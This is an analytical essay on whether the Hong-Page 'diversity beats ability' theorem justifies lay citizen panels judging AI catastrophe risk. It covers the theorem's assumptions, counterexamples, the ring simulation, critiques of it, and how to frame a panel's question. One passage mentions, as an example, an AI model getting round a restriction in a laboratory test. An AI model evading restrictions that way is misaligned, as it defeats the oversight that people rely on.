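# Does "diversity beats ability" hold for lay publics judging AI risk? Checking the conditions and designing a panel

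## The argument for letting a varied public judge AI risk

An AI catastrophe is very large and lasting harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to human extinction. Specialists who build AI systems or study how they fail are the natural candidates to judge how likely a catastrophe is and which precautions would make it less likely. Another option is a lay panel, a group of ordinary residents, usually picked by lot, who are briefed on a question, discuss it and give recommendations. The argument for asking one is often fairness, since everybody would suffer the harm. Some democratic theorists make a bolder claim, that a mixed group of ordinary people may answer hard public questions better than experts would. They base this on a finding about how groups solve problems.

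The diversity-beats-ability result is that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best solvers. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that gives 1,000 job applicants a test. The scores run from 60% to 90%, so everybody is reasonably able. The organisation can hire 20 of the highest scorers or 20 people at random, and Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random 20 do better at solving a hard problem together. Each solver tries to improve on the current answer and stops when she cannot. The top scorers tend to search in similar ways, so they stop in the same places, and adding one more helps little. People picked at random search differently from one another, so where one is stuck another can often carry on.

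A heuristic is a solver's way of looking for a better answer from a given starting point. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, describes two engineers who want to speed up an assembly line. One tries breaking each task into smaller ones and the other tries changing the order of the tasks, so they find different improvements. People also differ in how they picture the options. A cook with an alphabetical spice rack who sniffs the cumin may notice the curry beside it and prefer that. If the rack were ordered by colour, she might end up with cinnamon. Hong and Page count this difference as part of the heuristic when they prove their theorem, and this report does the same for convenience. Cognitive diversity then means that members of a group use different heuristics. It does not mean that they differ in age, sex, origin or opinion, although Page thinks that people's lives and identities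 often shape how they search.

### From hiring to democracy

Page brought the result to a wider readership in *The Difference* (2007), where he argued that an employer may gain more by hiring good students from many schools than by hiring the best students from the top one. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, then applied it to democratic theory. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) treats political deliberation as problem solving and argues that differences in how members think matter more than each member's ability. The easiest way to get these differences, she argues, is to include more people, even at some loss of average ability (her numbers-trump-ability argument). Because a whole country cannot deliberate together, Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, recommends choosing representatives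 by lot, since a lottery reproduces the population's mix of thinking while elections tend to favour people of a similar type.

In one of Landemore's examples, residents of Wooster Square, a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, wanted to stop muggings at a bridge. The police parked a car nearby in the evenings, which helped only while the car was there. Somebody suggested lights, but a city technician objected that a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lighting complicated. Somebody else asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said there was no money for them, and another participant thought of federal stimulus funds. The city put up three solar lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010, she writes, nobody had reported another mugging there.

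It illustrates well how a group can move from a poor answer to a better one, but two of the people who helped the group improve its answer were a technician and an accountant, and nobody gave the same problem to a second group for comparison. Landemore also points to Deliberative Polls, in which up to 500 people read briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts over two days or less, and to the British Columbia citizens' assembly of 2004, which worked on electoral reform for several months. She reports better-informed opinions from the polls and a sophisticated proposal from the assembly, which is evidence that lay people can cope with hard material, but not that they handle it better than experts. Landemore acknowledges that her argument is a priori and that someone would still have to show when its assumptions hold in real democracies.

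Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is an older argument for large groups that is easy to confuse with this one. It applies to votes on a question with two possible answers. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the right answer, the majority becomes more reliable as more people vote. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101. The voters don't have to propose answers, because both are given from the start.

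The diversity-beats-ability result concerns the search for better answers, in which members build on what others have found. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the result cannot apply to a yes-or-no question. If a solver can improve on the worse of two answers, she always finds the better one, so the problem is not hard for her. Landemore includes both deliberation to find the options and a majority vote to choose among them, but for the vote she relies on separate results about pooling predictions.

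### The conditions

Suppose a government picks 50 lay adults by lot and asks them which of eight safeguard packages for frontier AI training (the training of the most capable systems) leaves the lowest chance of catastrophe over ten years. We will call this group the example panel. One package might combine outside testing with a rule for halting a training run, and another might cap the computing power a developer may use. The government could instead ask 50 leading specialists. Whether it has reason to expect a better answer from the lay group depends on four conditions that Page lists informally and two that he leaves unstated.

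The problem has to be hard enough that no individual always finds the best answer. Page says that for a standard engineering problem, one can just ask an engineer. He adds in a footnote that if the best solver finds the best answer 99.9% of the time, a random group will not outdo a group of the best solvers.

The solvers also have to be capable. As Page points out, we can't put a group of anthropologists and economists in a physics laboratory and hope for cold fusion. Capability depends on the question, so economists who are useless in physics may be competent on tax policy. The formal model includes a strict capability condition: a solver never replaces an answer with a worse one, and can often improve it. A member of the example panel who hears a fluent case for a weak package and abandons a better one for it violates this condition.

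The potential solvers' heuristics must differ enough that, whenever the group reaches an answer short of the best, at least one of them can improve it, however slightly. On the example panel, a nurse might look for the step that a tired person will skip, and an auditor might ask who gains by keeping quiet about a failed test.

Page's remaining condition is that the groups have more than a handful of members and come from a large pool. If the pool holds only 15 people, the best ten "cannot help but be diverse", and they should beat a random ten. Fifty adults drawn from a whole country easily meet this condition. Fifty specialists may not, because if their field is small, the best 50 make up most of it and are about as varied as the whole field.

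Taken literally, these four conditions are not sufficient, although Page says they are. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, states ten assumptions behind the theorem, and two that are missing from Page's list matter a great deal for a panel.

All the solvers must share one scoring function, V, which ranks every candidate answer and is assumed to be correct. Landemore describes this as having an "oracle", a machine, a person or an inner intuition that can tell the group how good each proposal is. The residents of Wooster Square came close to having one, since they all wanted fewer muggings and could see whether the number fell. Members of the example panel may all want to avoid a catastrophe but still rank the eight packages differently, because they disagree about what each would do.

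The result also depends on how members combine their answers. Hong and Page require only that the group never stop at an answer that some member could still improve. A relay in which each member starts from the last one's answer, continuing until no one can improve it, meets this requirement, but a vote on everyone's first idea does not. Real people also have to understand each other's suggestions before they can build on them, and Hong and Page acknowledge that their model ignores communication and learning. A review of *The Difference* on the academic blog Crooked Timber called this omission the big gap in Page's argument.

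A panel that fails one of these conditions might still do better than the experts, and Page notes that the result can hold in other circumstances. But the theorem would no longer be a reason to expect it, so whoever set up the panel would need another.

### The argument applied to AI catastrophe

Landemore wrote about politics in general. Carried over to AI catastrophe, and with every premise in the open, the argument goes like this:

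1. Some ways of lowering the chance of AI catastrophe are better than others, and the members of a group can recognise, and agree on, which of two is better.
2. The question is hard: no single person, expert or not, always finds the best answer.
3. The leading experts search in similar ways, so a group of them gets stuck at the same answers.
4. Lay people, once they have had a briefing, do not swap an answer for a worse one and can often improve it.
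5. A lay panel from a large population is big enough, and varied enough in its heuristics, that some member can improve any answer short of the best.
6. The members work together in a way that lets each of them build on the best answer so far.
7. When all of this is true, a varied group almost always finds better answers than a group of the individually best solvers.
8. So a lay panel will almost always find a better answer about AI catastrophe than a panel of leading experts.

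Line 7 is the diversity-beats-ability result. It has critics (the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed"), but even somebody who accepts it fully has to defend lines 1 to 6 separately, as claims about people and about AI. The model also shows only that a diverse group can beat top performers who think alike. Hong and Page say that an ideal group would be both able and diverse, so a panel of specialists whom the government had picked for their differences might well beat both the lay panel and the leading experts. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, concludes that diversity alone cannot establish that democratic deliberation is superior to every non-democratic alternative.

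The argument appeals to people who worry about AI for two reasons. First, specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and about what would prevent it, so a government that wants to follow the experts must decide which ones. This disagreement is also a problem for line 3, because people who disagree that much may not be searching alike. Second, everyone bears the risk, including people who will never use the systems, which gives the public a claim to be heard whether or not it judges well. But line 8 is about judging well, and bearing a risk does not make anyone better at estimating it.

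An obvious objection is that AI risk is a technical subject. Landemore retells the sophist Protagoras's account of the Athenian assembly, where only carpenters and engineers got a hearing on building a warship, but anyone could speak about the city's general direction. Whether a society should run a certain risk for a certain benefit is a question about its general direction. The question of which of eight packages leaves the lowest chance of catastrophe looks much more like shipbuilding. However, Landemore thinks citizens can handle fairly technical matters, such as economic questions, if they have time to deliberate first.

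Her reason for preferring a lottery applies less well to a panel on AI risk, because the organisers know the question before they invite anyone. She prefers a lottery because an assembly will face problems nobody can foresee, and she grants that if people knew the problems in advance, they would do better to pick members with relevant knowledge and varied outlooks.

Nobody has seen how AI risk will turn out, either. Suppose one safeguard package leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe over ten years and another leaves 4%. Ten years without a catastrophe are 98% likely under the first and 96% likely under the second, so an observer would learn almost nothing from them about which package was better. Specialists also have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, which removes some of their advantage. That doesn't give the lay panel an advantage, because the varied solvers in the model win only by recognising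 a better answer when they reach one.

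## What the theorem and the simulation establish

Hong and Page support the claim that diversity beats ability with a theorem and a computer simulation in which ten solvers picked at random beat the ten best. The theorem doesn't prove the simulation's result, though people tend to cite the two together as if it did. Critics have attacked the two on different grounds.

### The assumptions

Let X be a finite set of possible answers. The scoring function V gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, and the best answer, x\*, scores 1. A solver is a function φ from answers to answers, and a search that starts at x stops at φ(x). On the example panel, X would be the eight safeguard packages, V would give higher scores to packages that leave a lower chance of catastrophe, and φ(x) would be the package a member ends up favouring when the discussion starts from package x. Φ is the pool of all the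 different solvers.

A solver's ability, E(φ), is her average score over all possible starting points. In the examples below, every starting point is equally likely, so the average is unweighted.

These are all ten of the assumptions that Romaniega lists:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| All solvers use the same scoring function. | V_φ = V for every φ in Φ |
| Exactly one answer is the best. | V(x) = 1 only when x = x\* |
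| No two answers tie. | if V(x) = V(y), then x = y |
| A solver never makes an answer worse. | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x |
| A second attempt by the same solver changes nothing. | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x |
| Every solver fails from at least one starting point. | for every φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x\* |
| Somebody in the pool can move on from any answer short of the best. | for every x ≠ x\* there is a φ with φ(x) ≠ x |
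| One solver has a higher average score than all the others. | E(φ\*) > E(φ) for every φ ≠ φ\* |
| Members work in relay until all of them are stuck. | the group stops at x only if φ(x) = x for every member |
| The supply of each solver is unlimited. | a draw from Φ can return the same φ any number of times |

The theorem requires each solver to meet only the first half of the capability condition. A solver who left every answer unchanged would pass, because it is enough for the pool as a whole to be able to improve answers. In Hong and Page's theorem, "diversity" means only that for every answer short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it.

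Hong and Page's paper omitted the rule against ties, and Thompson found a counterexample. Suppose two middling answers, b and c, have the same score. One solver always moves from b to c, another always moves from c to b, and the best solver is stuck at both. Some solver can move from each answer, as the paper requires, but no move raises the score, so the three together do no better than the best solver alone. A panel could likewise go back and forth between two equally good packages. The fault is easy to repair. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, treat it as a missing condition about ties and cite a 2015 reply by Page that works around it.

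The theorem compares two groups of N₁ solvers. The first is drawn at random from the pool, allowing repeats. The second consists of the N₁ solvers with the highest individual averages in a separate, larger draw of N solvers. Hong and Page prove that, under these assumptions, with probability one, there are values of N₁ and N for which the random group has the higher average score.

This does not fix the two sizes in advance. As Romaniega points out, they can depend on how the draws turn out, so in effect one keeps adding members to the random group until it contains the necessary people.

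### Four answers and three solvers

Romaniega gives a small example that meets all ten assumptions. There are four answers, a to d, and three solvers:

| Start | Score | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Starting from a, b, c and d in turn, Solver 1 ends with scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, which average 3/4. Solver 2 ends with 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1, and Solver 3 ends with 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Both average 11/16, so Solver 1 is the best.

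When all three work in relay from a, Solver 1 moves to b and gets stuck. Solver 2 then moves from b to c. Solver 3 can't improve on c, so Solver 1 takes another turn and moves to d. A search that starts at b or c joins this path partway, so the group always reaches d and its average is 1. A group made up only of copies of Solver 1 averages 3/4 however many copies there are, the same as Solver 1 alone, because every copy gets stuck at b when the search starts at a.

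Romaniega adds that in this example a group without Solver 1 cannot outperform her. That is true if outperforming her means reaching d from more starting points, but false for the average score, which the theorem uses. Together, Solvers 2 and 3 can get from a to b and from b to c, so they score 3/4 from a, b and c, and 1 from d. Their average is 13/16, slightly more than Solver 1's 12/16. So two weaker solvers can beat any number of copies of the strongest one without including her, which counts in Hong and Page's favour.

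But copies are an odd thing to compare them with. Suppose an employer has to hire two different solvers. If she chooses by ability, she takes Solver 1 and picks at random between the other two, who are tied. The pair is perfect with Solver 2 and averages 3/4 with Solver 3, so she can expect 7/8, or 0.875. If she picks both solvers at random, she can expect 41/48, or about 0.854. Choosing by ability now does slightly better, and the only change is that she can't hire the same solver twice. Romaniega makes the general point that the theorem no longer has to hold if the best group can't contain repeats.

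### Why the best group consists of copies

Thompson explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and Solver 1 is the best. The first group is chosen by throwing the die 50 times. The chance that any face is missing is less than 0.1%, so the group almost certainly includes all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. The second group is the 50 best solvers from 10,000 throws. Solver 1 comes up about 1,667 times in those throws, so this group is 50 copies of her. The copies get stuck wherever she would alone, and she fails from at least one starting point. The first group therefore does better on average.

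Hong and Page's proof works the same way for any finite pool, provided every solver has some chance of being picked in each draw. The chance that the random group lacks a solver it needs approaches zero as the group grows. As the larger draw grows, it includes more copies of the best solver, until they make up the whole top N₁.

So the members of the best group are alike because the pool is fixed while the number of draws is not, whether or not talented people think alike. In *The Difference*, Page explains the result by saying that the best problem solvers probably have similar heuristics, but Romaniega objects that Page is presenting an assumption as a finding. Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical members are an artefact of the simple version they published. In a more general version, from a 2002 working paper, they say that under reasonable conditions the best solvers are similar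 but not necessarily identical. Those conditions must rule out a solver who scores almost as well as the best one but searches quite differently.

Such solvers are easy to construct. Romaniega shows that two solvers can tie for best even when all starting points are equally likely and no two answers score the same, conditions that Hong and Page say guarantee a single best solver. Let answers a, b, c and d score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver moves from c to d but gets stuck at a and b. The other moves from a and b to c but gets stuck there. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach d, so no group can outperform them. An exact tie would be a coincidence, but real test scores are uncertain, and an organisation that couldn't separate its top two candidates might well hire both.

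The theorem therefore doesn't cover the hiring decision that Hong and Page use to introduce it. Thompson notes that the group sizes in the proof are generally larger than the number of distinct solvers, so an employer would need clones of her applicants and a staff of tens of thousands. In Romaniega's reading, the theorem compares the single best applicant with a group that has enough people in it to outperform that applicant.

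The example panel is even further from the theorem. Hong and Page draw both groups from one pool, and Romaniega shows that once the random group is large enough, it always includes the best solver. A panel of 50 residents would almost never include a leading AI specialist. To use the theorem, the government would have to show that the 50 residents can improve on the best specialist's solution without her help, and that the other 49 specialists would add nothing to what she can do alone.

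### The ring simulation

The simulation uses no clones. Hong and Page arrange 2,000 points on a ring and give each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three different step sizes, each at most 12 in one version and at most 20 in another. She goes through her list in order, looks ahead by each step size, and moves if the value there is higher.

For example, a solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 starts at point 194 on a smaller ring of 200 points. She checks point 195, finds a lower value and stays. She then checks point 198, finds a higher value and moves there. Her step of 11 leads to point 9, because the numbering restarts after 200. If the value there is higher still, she moves and returns to her first step size, checking point 10. She stops when none of her three steps leads to a higher value.

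Groups work in relay, as in the theorem. With steps of up to 12 there are 1,320 possible solvers, and with steps of up to 20 there are 6,840. Hong and Page rank them all by their average scores and compare the top ones with others picked at random. These are their averages over 50 trials:

| Group size | Longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
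| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Doubling the size of the groups halves the gap, because the 20 best solvers are more varied than the ten best.

The finding is easy to reproduce. Thompson repeated it with her own program. Grim and colleagues ran groups of nine on 1,000 different rings. The random group averaged 94.82, against 92.53 for the group of the best performers, and scored higher in 97.6% of the runs.

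In this simulation, randomly selected solvers are almost as able as the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually, only 1.5 points more than the random ten, who averaged 85.6. Every solver also has exactly three steps, so none can be better by knowing more ways to search. Because the worst solver is nearly as good as the best, the pool is a poor model of a group that contains both AI specialists and people who have never thought about AI.

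The values on the ring are random too, so a solver's good score on one ring doesn't predict its score on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the top scorers are better described as the luckiest, and they find that the result can reverse on more predictable problems.

### Why the theorem does not explain the simulation

Hong and Page present the theorem as the logic behind their simulation, but the simulation breaks the theorem's assumptions. Thompson considers the point with the second-highest value on the ring. Only the highest point is better, and no solver can reach it in one step unless it lies within the next 20 points, which happens on about 1% of rings. On the other 99% or so, no solver in the pool can move on from the second-highest point.

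There are many such points. A group is stuck at a point when that point is higher than every point its members can reach from it in one step. If the members have c different step sizes between them, this happens with probability 1/(c + 1), because the starting point and the c points within reach are all equally likely to be the highest. A single solver with three step sizes gets stuck at about a quarter of the 2,000 points. Even a group with all 20 step sizes gets stuck at about 95 of them.

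The groups are also far too small for the proof to apply. Each has ten members from a pool of 6,840, and the ten best are all different solvers, whereas the theorem requires them to be copies of the same solver.

Grim and colleagues accept that the simulation considerably weakens the theorem's conditions, and they regard the simulation, not the theorem, as the main evidence for the result. This seems right. Unlike the theorem, the simulation compares groups of a realistic size whose members all differ. But the main evidence is then a measured result for one artificial kind of problem rather than a proof.

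### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson thinks that the theorem, once corrected, has little content. Romaniega supports this with a proof that needs no clones and no probability. Whenever an answer falls short of the best, somebody in the pool can change it, and the change is an improvement because nobody makes an answer worse and no two answers tie. There are finitely many answers, so the whole pool eventually reaches the best one. The best solver working alone doesn't always reach it, so the pool does better. On this view, all the probability in the original paper serves to produce one group that contains everybody it needs and another that contains only copies of one solver.

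In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) rejects Thompson's criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, and thinks she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. Grim and colleagues agree that, apart from the problem with ties, her objections do little damage to how political theorists use the result.

Kuehn has a point that any valid proof draws out what is already in its premises, and that a short proof can still be useful if people hadn't noticed what followed from them. The triviality matters here because one premise is so close to the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that a lay panel would improve on the experts' best answer will also doubt that some member of the panel can always improve on it, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. According to Romaniega, Landemore overlooked this when she called it amazing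 that a random group should do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Hong and Page had assumed that a bunch of Einsteins can do no more than one Einstein.

The assumption about copies is also hard to defend as a harmless simplification. Thompson points out that ten copies of one program would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would divide up the walls. Romaniega imagines a magic wand that could make 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a very hard problem. The wand would be useless under Hong and Page's assumptions. It is more natural to assume that the copies would divide up the work, or that one could pick up where another left off and get further, but then a random group is no longer guaranteed to win.

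Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, in which an able group of limited variety does better than a fully varied group whose members are very slightly less able. The theorem assumes that one member can undo another's suggestion, so a group can end in deadlock. Romaniega claims only that the choice of assumptions determines which group does better, not that this theorem tells us anything about society either.

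If the assumptions hold and the random group is large enough, the group finds the best answer every time and all its members agree on it, which is a stronger result than beating the best solver. In the example panel, enough residents, given enough turns, would unanimously choose the safest package. This leads to a further objection: hardly anybody believes that about a real panel, so hardly anybody can believe that all the assumptions are exactly true of one. A defender can reply that a model may be useful when its assumptions are only roughly true, but she then needs some evidence that the result still holds in that case, and the theorem can't provide it.

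### Diversity or randomness

Thompson's other main objection is that the random groups in the simulation do well because they are random. Computer scientists have known for decades that adding random choices can make an algorithm much better, for instance in testing whether a number is prime, and she sees the ring as another case of this.

Thompson argues that if diversity explains Hong and Page's result, the most diverse groups should do better than random ones, and she tested this with an experiment. Hong and Page measure how different two solvers are by comparing their lists place by place, so the lists 1, 2, 5 and 1, 4, 5 differ in one place out of three. A group's diversity is the average over all its pairs. Thompson built several groups of ten with the highest diversity possible on this measure, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She also remarks that one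 could rename the same measure "hostility" and conclude that hostility beats ability.

But this is a bad measure of diversity, as one of her examples suggests. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different because they differ in every place, yet both solvers check the same steps and get stuck at the same points. A group can also have the maximum diversity and still use few of the available step sizes. If ten solvers have the lists 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 4, and so on round to 10, 1, 2, every pair differs in all three places, but together they use only ten of the 20 step sizes.

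A better measure is coverage, the share of all relevant heuristics that at least one member of the group has. On the ring, the simplest way to measure it is to count step sizes. Thompson lists the members of two groups from her replication. They look similar on the place-by-place measure, where the random ten score 131 out of a possible 135 and the best ten score 120. But the random ten together use 19 of the 20 step sizes (all except 4), which is 95% coverage, while the best ten use only ten, which is 50%. An average random group would use about 16 step sizes, fewer than Thompson's but still many more than the best ten.

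Coverage matters because a group's combined step sizes determine where it can get stuck. By the rough calculation above, ten step sizes leave about 180 sticking points on the ring and 19 leave about 100. The same ten solvers would do equally well whether a lottery or a committee picked them, so the lottery can help only by changing who is in the group.

Grim and colleagues report that some diverse groups regularly outperform random ones, as one would expect if coverage explains the difference. Seven solvers are enough to hold all 20 step sizes, while ten picked at random will usually miss a few. Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, took the same side in a separate 2019 article, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Thompson's experiment therefore counts against the place-by-place measure, but not against diversity.

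Her objection still has some use in designing a panel. Kuehn, who dismisses most of her critique, thinks her discussion of randomisation has considerable value for democratic theory. On the ring, an organiser could use a list of every solver's step sizes to choose a group with full coverage. Nobody has such a list for people, but a lottery can give reasonable coverage without one.

### A possible mechanism

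Page once wrote that the claim is true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true. That is a fair description of the theorem, once the rule against ties is added, because the theorem covers only cases where certain conditions hold. It is not a fair description of the general claim that varied groups beat able ones. Grim and colleagues give the example of Nunn, who in 2012 cited Hong and Page's models and theorems to support moving medicine away from its reliance on evidence-based methods and towards a mixture of approaches. Nobody had shown that medical problems resemble a ring of random numbers, or that doctors trained in evidence-based medicine all get stuck in the same places.

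Recent papers disagree about how much we can learn from the models. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's ring and a related model, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither model gives reliable evidence of whether and when it does. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

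These views are more compatible than they look. A weaker member who gets stuck in different places from the rest can be worth more to a group than another strong one. This effect doesn't depend on clones. It is how Solvers 2 and 3 beat Solver 1, and the random groups on the ring benefit from it without meeting the theorem's assumptions. So the assumptions are sufficient for the varied group to win but not necessary. How much a varied group gains, and whether that makes up for its lower individual ability, depends on the problem and the people. On the ring, the random group was a point and a half lower in individual ability but finished about two points ahead. Nobody has comparable figures for residents and AI specialists.

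## Put the question so that members can score answers alike

Organisers can't measure in advance how much a panel will gain from its variety, but they write its question, and the wording affects whether members can share a scoring function. In the model, all solvers rank any two answers in the same order, and each solver sees immediately whether a new answer is better than the last. On Hong and Page's ring, solvers do this by reading the number at each point. Panel members have no such numbers, and if the question is loosely worded, they have no reason to rank the answers alike.

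### Two sincere members who go round in circles

Suppose the government simply asks the example panel which package is best. One of the eight packages delays the release of each new system by a month for a short round of outside testing. Another delays it by a year for a full round. A third runs the full round during training, so it causes almost no delay. Two members, Ana and Ben, would both rank the third package first. They disagree about the other two because Ana cares more about safety and Ben cares more about what people lose by waiting.

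| Package | Ana's score | Ben's score | What Ana thinks of next | What Ben thinks of next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month delay | 0.4 | 0.6 | one-year delay | nothing |
| One-year delay | 0.6 | 0.4 | nothing | one-month delay, then testing during training |
| Testing during training | 1 | 1 | nothing | nothing |

The discussion starts from the one-month delay. Ana proposes a full year of tests, which she scores higher. Ben wants to shorten the year, and he first thinks of the one-month package. A month doesn't bother him, so he proposes that and looks no further. Ana proposes the year again, and this can repeat forever. Either of them would accept testing during training if someone mentioned it. If Ben had scored the one-month package below the one-year package, as Ana does, he would have rejected his first idea and gone on to his second, which was testing during training.

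A shared scoring function V makes such a circle impossible. Every move raises V, so Ana and Ben could return to where they started only if V(month) < V(year) < V(month). With two scoring functions, each move can raise one and lower the other. But agreement alone is not enough, because if Ana adopted Ben's scores, neither would ever leave the one-month delay.

In Romaniega's own theorem, the deadlock arises because one member mistakenly makes one answer worse and a colleague reverses the change. Ana and Ben have made no mistake by their own standards. Romaniega remarks that a common V seems to limit the theorem to technical problems, and he contrasts the political philosophers John Rawls and Gerald Gaus on this point. As he reads Rawls, reasonable people may score the options differently but still agree on the best one, while Gaus doubts that they would agree even on that. Ana and Ben fit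 Rawls's description but still get stuck.

### The value-diversity objection

One objection to Landemore's argument is that citizens' different values can end their search early. The group's answer then depends more on how good its members' individual ideas were, which favours experts. It is also unclear whose values make an answer correct, since the panel can do well by Ana's scores and badly by Ben's.

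Landemore replied that leaving fundamental differences of value out of her model was a simplification, which she defended, and that she was working on a more complex version that would include them. She also wrote that she did not need to assume disagreement away. Romaniega answers that the theorem's assumptions already do this, since any group that meets them ends up unanimous.

Landemore has also suggested that a divided group could vote for a provisional answer and carry on from there. This might work for Ana and Ben, depending on the vote. If the panel chooses the one-year delay and asks Ben to improve it without going back, he will think of testing during training. If it chooses the one-month delay, Ben has no further ideas and the panel has just voted down Ana's only idea. In a long discussion, members would also have to keep track of every vote in case one had been a mistake.

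Her simplification is easier to defend for a panel with a single question than for a parliament. If the government asks which package leaves the lowest chance of catastrophe, Ben's dislike of waiting doesn't affect which answer is correct. Somebody must still decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, but that can be a separate decision. If one package is best by everybody's values, it doesn't matter whose values define the correct answer, but the example of Ana and Ben shows that the panel may still fail to find it.

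### Facts and standards of evidence

Narrowing the question removes only the disagreement about values. Ben might now argue that a year's delay would drive developers to countries with no rules and so make a catastrophe more likely. He and Ana would then repeat the same cycle of disagreement, this time over a fact. At least one of them must be wrong, but they may have no way to find out who.

Small factual errors do no harm, because a solver's moves depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose two packages really leave a 2% and a 4% chance of catastrophe. A member whose estimates are each off by less than one percentage point will still rank them correctly, and so will a pessimist who doubles both figures to 4% and 8%. Members who disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe may therefore still rank the packages identically, so asking them for that probability tells organisers little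 about whether they score alike. The harmful errors are those that affect some packages more than others, such as a mistaken belief about where developers would move.

Two members may also agree on their values and on everything that has happened so far, but want different amounts of proof. If an AI model got round a restriction in a laboratory test, one member might see this as a good reason to prefer a package that can halt a training run, while another might give it no weight until the same thing had happened outside a laboratory. More detail about the test is unlikely to resolve their disagreement. They would have to agree on what a laboratory test can show, preferably before they know which package the result supports.

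### Nobody can observe the score

Members who rank the packages alike may still all be wrong, and the panel has nothing like the number on the ring to correct them. Landemore defends her "oracle" by saying that people's scores need only be approximate, and that the oracle lets people recognise a better answer once somebody suggests it. Her example is the Wason task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. She reports that about 90% get it wrong, but that 95% of the time people recognise the right solution once somebody explains it.

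Unlike the answer to the card puzzle, a safeguard package can't be checked with a short proof. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help much either. Somebody who starts with even odds on whether a package leaves a 2% or a 4% chance of catastrophe per decade would need about 145 decades without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 2%, and the government can only try one package at a time. Romaniega notes more generally that V is not observable. It is easier to find out how each member scores the answers, but the theorem needs a V that all members share.

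Benson argues that the oracle assumption underestimates how complex political problems are. He builds a model without it, in which diversity helps because each type of thinker brings diminishing returns. This gives a government some reason to choose a varied panel even when nobody can see the score. Benson argues that a lottery secures this benefit better than elections or rule by the knowledgeable. But this reason is weaker than the one the theorem would provide, since on his account diversity alone doesn't determine which group does better.

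Organisers can also ask members to score something observable instead of the chance of catastrophe. If all members use the same substitute, W, and the other assumptions hold, the panel will find the package with the highest W. How good that package is depends on how closely W follows V near the top of the ranking.

Near-term forecasts are the substitute most like the feedback on the ring, because somebody can eventually check them. Members could forecast, for each package, whether outside testers will find a dangerous ability that a developer missed within the next 12 months. But the panel would probably have to make its recommendation before the year was up, and if the government adopted one package, nobody could ever check the forecasts for the other seven. A member who predicts next year's test findings well may still predict catastrophes badly, and the panel couldn't compare the two skills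 because there are no past AI catastrophes. Landemore and Page have argued that a group solving a problem should aim for consensus but a group making a prediction generally should not, because remaining disagreement can make its combined forecast more accurate. The example panel has to do both, so it could agree on how to compare the packages and still let each member keep her own forecasts.

Incident rates count things that have already gone wrong, such as AI systems leaking data or acting without permission. A package that requires developers to report incidents will raise the recorded number even if it makes their systems safer. A package might also halve everyday incidents but do nothing about the rare failures that could lead to a catastrophe. Tests give results sooner and are repeatable, but they measure today's systems under test conditions, while the panel has to judge ten years of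 systems, most of which don't exist yet.

The most practical substitute is a short list of agreed criteria, such as whether outsiders can check that a developer is complying, whether the safeguards apply during training or only at release, and whether a developer could escape them by moving abroad. Members can discuss each criterion on the spot. But if the list omits something important, it will lead everyone to the same wrong package. Members can also disagree about how much each criterion should count. Suppose one package scores 8 and 4 on two criteria and another scores 5 and 6. The first package wins on average score, 6 to 5.5, if the criteria count equally, but loses, 5 to 5.75, if the second criterion counts three times as much as the first.

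Rough criteria produce ties as well. If members give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, only seven totals are possible, so at least two of the eight packages must tie. Romaniega expects ties to be common in real life, because people treat two options as equal when they can't tell them apart. Kuehn argues that a simple tie-breaking rule solves the problem, just as shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still reach the cashier. Romaniega replies that such a rule chooses between the tied answers but doesn't help anyone find a better one.

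It therefore makes sense to rank the packages by criteria and to use forecasts, incident records and test results as evidence on each criterion. If different kinds of evidence favour different packages, the panel should say so in its recommendation.

### Why "pause or not?" won't do

The theorem's assumptions can't all hold when a question has only two answers, even if members share a scoring function. John Weymark, an economist at Vanderbilt University, proves this in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* and observes that deliberative assemblies often limit themselves to two options.

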